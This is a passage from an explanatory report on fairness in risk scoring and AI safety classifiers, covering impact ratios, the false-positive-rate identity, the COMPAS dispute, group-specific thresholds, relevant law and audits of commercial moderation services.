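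They also examined ten models from a recruitment company, using data on about 77,000 candidates. The company's actual cut-off was a score of 50 out of 100. In four of the 20 combinations of model and protected attribute, the median and the actual cut-off gave different results under the four-fifths rule for at least one group. In three of those four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off but not at the median. For example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the actual cut-off. Another of the three was nearly a tie, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.79. The median rule was therefore usually adequate for this company, but it would be less reliable for an employer that interviews one applicant in 50.

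As alternatives, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both measures include cut-offs that no employer would use, unless the auditor gives more weight to the likely ones. The researchers' company, Holistic AI, warned the city during its consultation that the city's metric could give misleading results when scores have two peaks. The adopted rule still uses the median. It took effect in July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

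The method works poorly for safety classifiers. In the running example, 90% of requests have the lowest score, 0.01, so that is also the median. The scoring rates are 7.5% for group A and 20% for group B, the same as the flag rates at a threshold of 0.1. With finer scores, half of all requests would be above the median, and the audit would mostly compare harmless requests with each other. If the operator instead reported a safety score, equal to 1 minus the risk score, the median would be 0.99. No request would score above it, so the impact ratio would be zero divided by zero.

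The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. At a threshold of 0.3, the system allows 97% of group A's requests and 92% of group B's, an impact ratio of 0.95. The flag rates are 3% and 8%, a ratio of 0.375. *Adversarial Multiplicity* defines the impact ratio by the favourable decision, which here is allowing the request. By that definition, almost any system passes the four-fifths rule when flags are rare. The example passes at all four thresholds, even where group B's false positive rate is three times group A's.

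Filippi and colleagues advise auditors who know the real threshold to test the decisions it produces. The operator of a safety classifier knows its threshold and can compare the groups' false positive rates and recall there and at any other threshold it might adopt.

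## Why can a calibrated score give groups different error rates?

In the running example, a score of 0.30 means the same risk in both groups, but a threshold of 0.30 flags 4.66% of group B's harmless requests and only 1.32% of group A's. The gap follows from simple arithmetic, which was also behind the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness.

### An identity that links the error rates

Any set of yes-or-no decisions produces four counts: harmful items flagged (TP, for true positives), harmless items flagged (FP), harmful items missed (FN) and harmless items allowed (TN). The false positive rate is the product of three ratios of these counts:

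FP / (FP + TN) = (TP + FN) / (FP + TN) × FP / TP × TP / (TP + FN)

On the right, TP + FN and TP each appear once above a line and once below, so they cancel. The first ratio is the odds that an item is harmful, the second is the number of false alarms per correct flag, and the third is recall. Writing *p* for prevalence, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision and TPR (true positive rate) for recall gives

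FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The table applies this to both groups at a threshold of 0.3.

| | Odds of harm | False alarms per correct flag | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.0320 | 0.739 | 0.556 | 1.32% |
| Group B | 0.0593 | 1.222 | 0.643 | 4.66% |
| B divided by A | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.16 | 3.54 |

All three factors are higher for group B. If group B's precision and recall matched group A's, its false positive rate would fall to 2.44%, but that would still be 1.85 times group A's rate, because harmful requests are more common in group B.

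*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups differ in prevalence and a classifier has equal precision in both, it can't also have equal recall and equal false positive rates. The only exception is a precision of 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero. The gap can appear mainly in recall. For example, at a threshold of 0.9, precision is 90% in both groups and the false positive rates are almost equal, but recall is 29.0% in group A and 16.1% in group B.

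### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It then checked which defendants were arrested again within two years.

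| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrest among those who scored 1 to 4 | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as medium or high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants.

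Northpointe replied, as Chouldechova recounts, that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, so a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Other researchers showed that it was also well calibrated. ProPublica's own counts mostly support the reply. Precision differs between the races by about 4 points, which is only just small enough to be due to chance. Among low scorers, reoffending rates differ by 6 points, which is too much to be due to chance, although Corbett-Davies and Goel say COMPAS has equal predictive values on both sides of the cut-off. A calibrated score can still produce such a gap if the mix of low scores differs between races.

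Both sides were therefore describing the same table, and the identity connects their figures. The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, recall was 1.38 times as high, and the number of false alarms per correct flag was 0.85 times as high. Multiplying these gives 1.91, the ratio of the false positive rates. If precision and recall had been identical for both races, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

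Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics argued was too low, doesn't remove the imbalance. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that if Northpointe had equalised the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, the miss rate for Black defendants would have had to rise to about 70%.

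She also shows how the gap can cause harm even when precision is equal. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between the two groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a score of 5 or more added 60 days in jail. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 27 extra days on average and white defendants about 14.

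An error in ProPublica's data affects the evidence based on precision more than the evidence based on error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the data inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes false positive rates and miss rates. Precision depends on prevalence, and the identity implies that precision across all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%.

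### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar one for scores, using three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

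All three can hold together only when the groups have equal prevalence or when prediction is perfect, meaning that an item's features always reveal whether it is harmful.

The proof needs only a few lines. When scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of harmful items in it. In group A, for example, the 8,000 scores add up to 248. If *x* is the average score of harmless items and *y* the average score of harmful ones, then

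(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold in both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the prevalence *p* is also the same, the two groups have the same equation, so the three conditions can all hold, though they aren't guaranteed to. Giving every item the same score would then satisfy all three, but the score would be useless.

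In the running example, harmless requests have an average score of 0.019 in group A and 0.037 in group B, while harmful requests average 0.40 in group A and 0.38 in group B. The averages for harmless requests differ by less than 0.02, but group B's is almost double group A's.

The theorem holds even if the scorer knows the true share of harmful items for every combination of features, and even if it assigns scores partly at random. It assumes that items with the same features carry the same risk whatever their group, but this rules out no cases, because group membership can be one of the features. The result applies to scores from human judges as well as algorithms. A score can almost meet all three conditions only if prevalence is almost equal across groups or prediction is almost perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up.

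### Calibrated scores and equal error rates can coexist

These theorems don't rule out using a calibrated score to make decisions with equal error rates across groups. Many readers thought they did, which Petersen and colleagues call a misconception. Each theorem places both of its requirements on the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues require calibration and balance of the score, while Chouldechova requires equal precision and equal error rates of the decisions.

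Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when a calibrated score can give two groups equal error rates at a shared threshold. They start from the decisions, which a calibrated score can produce if, in each group, the share of harmful items is at least the threshold among flagged items and below it among allowed items. One such score assigns each flagged item its group's precision, and each allowed item the share of harmful items among its group's allowed items. The remaining step is to find decisions that meet this condition and have equal error rates.

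In the running example, if a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the least harmful way to equalise both error rates is to keep group B's threshold at 0.3 and make group A's decisions worse. The system would still flag every group A request it already flags, plus a random 57% of group A's requests that score 0.10 and a random 1% of those that score 0.01.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
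|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 138 | 159 | 72 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 102 | 361 | 88 |
| Recall | 55.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.32% | 4.66% | 4.66% |
| Precision | 57.5% | 30.6% | 45% |

Group A's flagged requests would receive a new score of 0.306, and its other requests 0.012. Both scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.3 separates them. But total errors would rise from the equivalent of 790 false alarms to the equivalent of 964. The groups would share a threshold only because the operator had rebuilt group A's scores to fit it, discarding information and adding randomness. Precision would still differ between the groups, as the identity implies.

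This simple construction discards more information than necessary. Reich and Vijaykumar give a method that stays as close as possible to the original scores. Their solution is for a particular threshold, but it can cover a range of thresholds if it assigns no scores within that range. A solution may not exist if the classifier's features carry too little information. On the COMPAS data, with a threshold equivalent to a 54% risk, they removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

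A second test measured how much this can increase a decision maker's losses. It used a US household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and simulated a lender that approved only applicants with at least about a 90% chance of doing so. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Equalising those rates put both at 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Also requiring calibrated scores did not raise the loss further. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common precaution, lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and produced a loss 14% above the original. This test equalised only the approval rate of creditworthy applicants, so it is weaker evidence about equalising both error rates.

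A calibrated score can also rank people equally well in each group. ProPublica found that COMPAS put pairs of white defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time and pairs of Black defendants 62.3% of the time. Petersen and colleagues construct two groups with identical ROC curves, perfectly calibrated scores and different prevalence. A shared threshold can still fall at a different point on that curve for each group, which gives the groups different error rates.

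### Error rates depend on how risk is distributed

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unequal treatment, because of a problem called inframarginality. A threshold marks the margin, where the risk is just high enough to justify a flag. An error rate also counts items far from the margin, so it depends on how many of those a group has.

Suppose group B's users send another 4,850 requests that score 0.01. The system flags none of them and treats every earlier request as before, so a person whose harmless request scored 0.30 is no better off. But group B now has about 6,690 harmless requests instead of 1,888, so its false positive rate falls from 4.66% to 1.32%, the same as group A's.

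Auditors sometimes try to allow for such differences by comparing similar people. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7. The remaining gap could come from unfair scoring or from differences in risk that those four factors don't capture.

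Miscalibration is more direct evidence of unfairness than a difference in error rates. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A judge who treats a 7 the same way for everyone therefore holds women to a stricter standard.

A score can pass a calibration test and still be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank that ignores applicants' incomes and scores them only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. Similarly, an operator in the running example could merge group B's scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 into a single score of 0.205, since 78 of those 380 requests are harmful. The scores would stay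 perfectly calibrated, but with the threshold at 0.2 the system would flag all 380 requests, and group B's false positive rate would rise from 4.66% to 16.1%. Comparing AUROC between groups would not reveal the problem, because group B's would fall from 0.886 to 0.861, still higher than group A's 0.836.

Inframarginality can explain a gap in error rates, but it doesn't excuse the gap, because the distribution of risk scores depends partly on the classifier and the features it uses. A classifier that was more accurate on group B's requests might score some of those now at 0.30 near 0 and others near 1, which would eliminate most of the false alarms. If a company has collected little good training data from one group, that group will tend to have more scores in the uncertain middle. Its higher false positive rate then results from the company's choices, even though the scores are calibrated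 and the threshold is the same for everyone.

### When the labels are biased

The identity and both theorems assume that the labels are correct. For COMPAS, the label was a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor offences such as drug use. A model trained on arrests can then overestimate the risk for Black defendants and still appear calibrated, because the data used to check it contain the same bias.

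Reoffenders whom the police never catch cause a related error. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants who count as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. If police are less likely to catch reoffenders of one race, the measured difference in prevalence will also be wrong. The gap between 51.4% and 39.4% would disappear if police were 23% less likely to arrest a white reoffender than a Black one. Arrest records alone can't show whether this is the case.

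One response is to use arrests for violent crime as the outcome, because researchers generally believe they are less biased than arrests for minor offences. On COMPAS's separate score for violence, ProPublica found false positive rates of 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants. Bias in arrests for minor offences is therefore unlikely to explain the whole racial gap in false positives, though arrests for violence may be biased as well.

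For a safety classifier, the labels usually come from human reviewers or another model. Suppose that reviewers in the running example misunderstood 50 of group B's harmless requests and labelled them harmful. Only 62 of its 2,000 requests would really be harmful, or 3.1%, the same as in group A. The equal-prevalence exception would then apply, and the apparent conflict between fairness metrics would be a result of the labelling errors. If the same proportion of requests labelled harmful were mislabelled at every score, group B's precision at a threshold of 0.3 would really be about 25% instead of the measured 45%, and its false positive rate would be 6.2% instead of 4.66%.

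An audit that relied on the original labels would miss all of this and report perfect calibration. A court can't go back and observe crimes that nobody detected, but the operator of a safety classifier can often have other reviewers relabel a sample of the same requests without seeing the first labels or the scores.

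## Should the threshold differ between groups?

In the running example, the classifier flags harmless requests from group B 3.5 times as often as those from group A. If a second round of labelling confirms the labels, the operator can still make the two rates equal by giving each group its own threshold.

### How to equalise the error rates of an existing score

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe a method for reaching equalized odds that leaves the classifier alone and changes only the decisions:

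1. Draw an ROC curve for each group.
2. Find the pairs of false positive rate and recall that the system can reach in every group.
3. Choose the pair with the lowest total cost of errors, and set each group's decisions to produce it.

The second step mixes thresholds at random. If the system applies a threshold of 0.3 to a random half of a group's requests and 0.1 to the rest, its error rates for that group are halfway between those of the two thresholds. In this way, it can reach any point below the group's curve that is still better than guessing.

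The groups can share both error rates only where their curves cross, unless one group's decisions are deliberately made worse. In the example, the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 8.3% and a recall of 71%. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the errors at that point are as bad as 1,214 false alarms, compared with 790 for a single threshold of 0.3. Hardt and colleagues warn that a crossing point may be a poor trade-off, and their method searches for a point under both curves where the errors do less harm.

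The group with the lower curve therefore limits which pairs the two groups can share. Here that is group B at every false positive rate below 8.3%. The best shared pair is the one group B already has at a threshold of 0.3, and the system matches it in group A by flagging some low-scoring requests at random. This is the solution from the previous section, which raised group A's false alarms from 102 to 361.

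An operator could instead equalise only one of the two rates. The table shows the cheapest way to do each.

| Aim | Share of group B's 0.30 scores flagged | False positive rate (A, B) | Recall (A, B) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.3 | 100% | 1.32%, 4.66% | 55.6%, 64.3% | 790 |
| Equal recall | 68% | 1.32%, 3.47% | 55.6%, 55.6% | 806 |
| Equal false positive rates | 10% | 1.32%, 1.32% | 55.6%, 40.1% | 835 |
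| Threshold of 0.6 for group B | 0% | 1.32%, 0.95% | 55.6%, 37.5% | 840 |
| Equalized odds | 100% | 4.66%, 4.66% | 64.3%, 64.3% | 964 |

With only five scores, equalising a rate exactly across groups means flagging some requests at random. Finer scores would remove the need for randomness, because each group could have whatever threshold produced the chosen rate. Random flagging is hard to explain to users whose requests are flagged, and an attacker can easily exploit it by resending the same request. Moving group B's threshold to 0.6 avoids the randomness and results in almost the same loss as equalising false positive rates exactly.

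### Who gains and who loses?

Raising group B's threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 lets through the group's 100 requests that score 0.30. This benefits the people who sent the 70 harmless requests but hurts the victims of the 30 harmful ones. Each miss counts as four false alarms, so the change adds the equivalent of 120 false alarms and removes 70, a net increase of 50.

Decisions on group A's requests stay the same, but some of its users have a new complaint, because the system still refuses 70 harmless requests from group A that score 0.30 while allowing requests from group B with the same risk.

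Whether group B gains overall depends on who the victims are. If the harmful requests are mostly attempts to harass other members of group B, the group bears both kinds of error, and its total rises from 248 to 298. If the victims are mostly outsiders, group B's users gain while outsiders bear most of the added harm.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about pretrial detention. Equalising false positive rates would make the standard too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants. Since people mostly commit violent crime within their own communities, Black communities would bear much of the resulting harm, and both groups could end up worse off.

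*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example in which a diabetes test is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 1.5% risk. By that standard, doctors would test 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Equalising these rates at about 85% would make every group worse off, because doctors would test some white patients who don't need it and skip some patients in the other groups who do. But the person tested is also the one who benefits, whereas a safety classifier refuses one person's request to protect someone else. A rule that is worse overall can therefore still be better for the users it favours.

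### The case for one threshold

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that if each type of error is equally harmful whoever it affects, a single threshold on the true risk gives the best total result. A single threshold also applies the same standard of risk to every individual. If flag rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups, the paper proves that the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each group, because flagging the highest risks within a group catches the most harm for any given number of false alarms.

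"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates what would be lost by requiring equality between groups. It uses predictions of violent reoffending for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data, and compares rules that each detain 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who were low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
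| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that a single threshold would have released the person, and the increases are relative to using that threshold. But among defendants who did not go on to reoffend violently, the single threshold would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also count only immediate effects, and they measure crime by arrests, which has the problems described in the previous section.

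*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) defends the same position on philosophical grounds. Long argues that a fair procedure uses its threshold to give proper weight to the interests of each person it puts at risk of a mistake. Miscalibration is unfair because it amounts to an unequal threshold. Suppose that 80% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants who score 8 are arrested again, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. Each Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance for a white defendant. The effect is the same as if the judge had used accurate scores and openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

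Scoring all of group B's requests one step too high, as in an earlier example, has the same effect. Correcting one group's scores restores a common standard, even though it may look like special treatment.

Long accepts different thresholds where errors are worse for one group. He suggests that pretrial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher bar for detaining them. Under the cost rule, group B's threshold should likewise rise from 0.3 to 0.6 if a mistaken refusal harmed its members more than 1.71 times as much as it harmed members of group A. This could be true if group B depends on the service for medical or legal information it can't easily get elsewhere. The greater harm would justify the change even if both groups had the same false positive rate.

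### Do harmless users pay for their group?

To supporters of equal error rates, it seems unfair to refuse harmless users in group B more often because other members of their group send more harmful requests.

Long argues that unequal false positive rates alone give nobody grounds to complain of unfairness, using grading as an example. One class section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and another has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs are correct in both. The teacher has therefore wrongly given a B to two of the 20 A papers in the first section (a false positive rate of 10%) and four of the 10 in the second (40%). Students whose papers deserve an A are four times as likely to be marked down in the second section, but the same paper would have received the same grade in the first, so they have no reason to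 wish to be there.

He also argues that equal false positive rates lead to implausible advice when a flag helps the person flagged. If a programme gave money to people at high risk of arrest, equalising the rates would mean setting a higher bar for Black applicants. A safety classifier can raise the same problem. If a flag for suicidal thoughts displayed a helpline number, few people would want to show it less often to one group merely because that group had a higher false positive rate.

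The grading argument depends on the same paper getting the same grade in either section, but a classifier may not treat requests that way. Suppose it learned that requests in a certain dialect are more often harmful, and raised the score of every request in that dialect. A harmless user whose request was blocked could then truthfully say that the same question in standard English would have passed. The scores could still be calibrated in both groups, because requests in the dialect are in fact more often harmful.

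Hardt and colleagues show that this is hard to detect. They construct two situations with identical scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best score uses the group itself, or a stand-in such as the language a person speaks at home, so it raises or lowers everyone's score by group. In the other, the best score uses only a factor that directly affects the outcome, such as income when predicting loan repayment. Most people would object more to the first, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can tell the two apart.

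Group thresholds cancel out the penalty for group membership in the first situation but impose one in the second. An operator who finds a gap should therefore look at the requests behind it. For example, the operator could rewrite group B's harmless requests in group A's style without changing their meaning, then compare the scores. If the scores fall, group B's harmless users have a legitimate complaint that Long's argument doesn't address.

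Another argument for equalized odds is that it gives companies a reason to improve their classifiers. Hardt and colleagues say that the worst-served group limits the results for everyone, so the decision maker bears the consequences of poor predictions and will want better data on that group. The running example supports this. Suppose the operator could raise group B's ROC curve to the level of group A's wherever it is now lower. Under equalized odds, the total cost would fall from 964 to 766, a reduction of 198. With a single threshold, it would fall from 790 to 766, a reduction of only 24. But once the curves matched, equalized odds would give the operator no reason to further improve the scores for group B alone.

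A rule that covers only false positive rates can give operators an incentive to make a classifier less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel made risk scores for Black defendants less accurate by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together. The two races' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUROC of 0.57 instead of 0.76. An operator could do something similar in the running example by giving all of group B's requests that score 0.01 or 0.30 the same score, 0.027. The scores would stay calibrated and group B's false positive rate would fall to 0.95%, but the system would miss 30 more harmful requests. A rule that also required equal recall would expose this, because group B's recall would fall to 37.5%.

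### Can a provider know the group, and may it use it?

To use Hardt and colleagues' method, a provider must know each item's group when it makes the decision. An AI provider rarely knows a user's ethnicity or religion, but it could often guess them from names, topics and wording. Because such features can reveal group membership, Hardt and colleagues reject the idea that a system becomes fair simply by ignoring it. But guessing would mean building a sensitive profile of every user, including those who had chosen not to reveal anything. Some guesses would also be wrong. If they were right for 90% of the requests in each group of the running example, the system would apply group B's threshold to 1,800 requests from group B and 800 from group A.

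Groups defined by the text itself, such as its language, are easier to recognise but also easier to imitate. If the system flagged requests in one language at 0.6 and all others at 0.3, attackers would translate their requests into the language with the higher threshold. The harmful share of requests in that language would rise, and the figures used to set its threshold would no longer be accurate.

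The law also sets limits. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds government bodies, and courts closely examine any government decision based explicitly on race or gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel note in the 2023 version of their paper that the Supreme Court has barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawmakers did not write these rules for chatbot filters, so it is uncertain how courts would apply them. But a company that set thresholds by race would be taking an obvious legal risk.

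A single threshold can also be unlawful. In American employment and housing law, a neutral rule can be illegal if it harms a protected group without a good reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. No American law in their account requires equal error rates, although a bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have required them of the tools courts use before trial.

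Courts have been more accepting of using group membership to make scores more accurate. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a 5, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this mismatch. The state's supreme court approved the practice in 2016 because it improved accuracy, though the case did not settle whether the practice meets the equal protection guarantee.

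European Union law also restricts both approaches. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits companies from treating customers less favourably because of their ethnic origin. It also prohibits neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accurate statistics may not justify unequal treatment. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on sound data. The General Data Protection Regulation also makes it hard to collect data on group membership, since it prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religion unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

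### Thresholds for verified users

Vetted access, such as Anthropic's programme for biologists, also treats users differently, but it can apply the same standard of risk to everyone. In the running example, a score of 0.30 means a 30% risk in both groups, so knowing a user's group doesn't change the risk estimate. Knowing a user's professional role can change it, because a classifier that reads only the request can't take that role into account. A question about how a computer worm spreads may be worrying from an anonymous account but routine from a security researcher.

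Suppose that, among requests with the same score, the odds of harm are one-tenth as high with verification as without it. The operator still flags any request whose risk of harm is at least 0.2.

| Risk score | Risk from a verified researcher | Decision for others | Decision for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4% | Flag | Allow |
| 0.60 | 13% | Flag | Allow |
| 0.90 | 47% | Flag | Flag |

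This is equivalent to raising the threshold on the original score to 0.71 for verified researchers, but everybody faces the same limit on risk.

The harm from each kind of error may also differ between groups. A mistaken refusal can delay a researcher's work for days, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for researchers. But a malicious expert could do more harm with an answer than an amateur could, which is a reason to set a lower one. If a miss were as bad as 20 false alarms, the system should refuse requests whose risk is above about 4.8%, including researchers' requests that score 0.60.

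The tenfold reduction is an assumption the operator would have to test. Attackers have reason to steal or buy verified accounts, and a few such accounts could send a large share of the high-scoring requests. The operator should therefore keep measuring the harm from verified accounts separately.

Vetting can also create a gap between groups. A researcher at a well-known university can easily prove who they are, while an independent researcher, or one in a country where the operator can't verify identities, may not be able to. If a larger share of group A's experts pass vetting, group A's false positive rate will fall, while more of group B's experts will stay under the ordinary filter. The operator can reduce this problem by accepting several kinds of proof and comparing rejection rates between groups.

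### Improving the score

Setting thresholds by group affects who bears the errors of an existing score, but a better score can reduce those errors. In the running example, 340 of group B's requests score 0.10 or 0.30, and 54 of them are harmful. Suppose better training data let the classifier separate these into 70 requests that score 0.60, 42 of them harmful, and 270 that score about 0.04, 12 of them harmful. The threshold stays at 0.3 for everyone.

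| Group B | Present score | Better score | Present score, threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 88 | 46 | 18 |
| Misses | 40 | 28 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 4.66% | 2.44% | 0.95% |
| Recall | 64.3% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Total cost, both groups | 790 | 700 | 840 |

Harmless users and potential victims both gain from the better score, and group A loses nothing. Group B's false positive rate would still be almost twice group A's. To equalize the rates, an operator would have to miss more harm in group B or refuse more harmless requests in group A.

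Better scores take time and money, and the data may be scarce for the groups that need them most. Changing a threshold takes minutes, so it can serve as a stopgap when a classifier is clearly overestimating the risk of one group's requests. Hardt and colleagues prove that equalized odds requires only adjusting the decisions after training, provided the score already captures everything the features reveal about risk. Real classifiers' scores don't capture all of it. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) found that the method can be "highly suboptimal" and concluded that developers need to build the fairness requirement into training.

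## Whom do moderation tools wrongly flag?

The gap between groups A and B is hypothetical, but researchers have measured real ones in toxicity classifiers, commercial moderation services and language models that refuse requests. Each measurement depends on the threshold, dataset and labels used, and some of the gaps would be very different at another threshold.

### Identity terms and dialect

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites early research by Dixon and colleagues (2018), which found that toxicity classifiers mistook the mere mention of an identity for hate. People often attack certain groups online, so those groups' names appear in many abusive training comments, and a classifier learns to treat the names as signs of abuse. In the early version of Perspective, the effect was too strong for any single threshold to correct.

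Moderation tools can also wrongly flag text because of its dialect. Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of what they called White-aligned English. Reviewers' stereotypes may be part of the cause, because they can affect the labels that classifiers learn from. An audit that uses similar labels will miss the resulting mistakes.

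A classifier can also learn the wrong patterns from narrow training data. In one collection of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on them may partly be learning to recognise individual authors' writing styles.

### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. They used four datasets and compared comments about eight groups. One dataset, Civil Comments, contains fairly long comments by real people. Another, ToxiGen, was written largely by a language model, and the hate in it is mostly implicit, meaning that it avoids slurs. Half the comments in each of these two datasets are hateful.

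| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Miss rate | ToxiGen: false positive rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 79.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 65.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

The miss rate the paper reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because the paper's accuracy figure of 70.3% would mean a miss rate of about 54%.

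The results table doesn't list the thresholds behind these error rates. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poor thresholds caused some of the errors, because AUROC tended to be higher than accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence, since on a balanced dataset AUROC is normally at least as high as accuracy even at the best threshold. But for Perspective on ToxiGen, a short calculation supports them. If recall never exceeds the false positive rate by more than *J* at any threshold, then

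AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − *J*)² / 2

An AUROC of 82.9% therefore requires a *J* of at least 0.415, or an accuracy of at least 70.8% on balanced data. Perspective's accuracy was 61.6%, so a different threshold would have produced at least nine more correct decisions in every 100. The errors show that the threshold was too high for these comments, but lowering it would also have flagged more harmless comments elsewhere.

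A different threshold would have helped much less with Google's worst result. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless comments about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. On a test set that combined comments about Jewish people with a random sample of the whole dataset, the service's AUROC was 49%, about the same as ranking them at random.

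Hartmann and colleagues used this measure, called pinned AUC, to compare groups. Like group AUROC, it can miss a gap in false alarms. In the running example, pinned AUC would be slightly higher for group B (about 0.88) than for group A (about 0.85). The researchers who introduced it later acknowledged its limitations.

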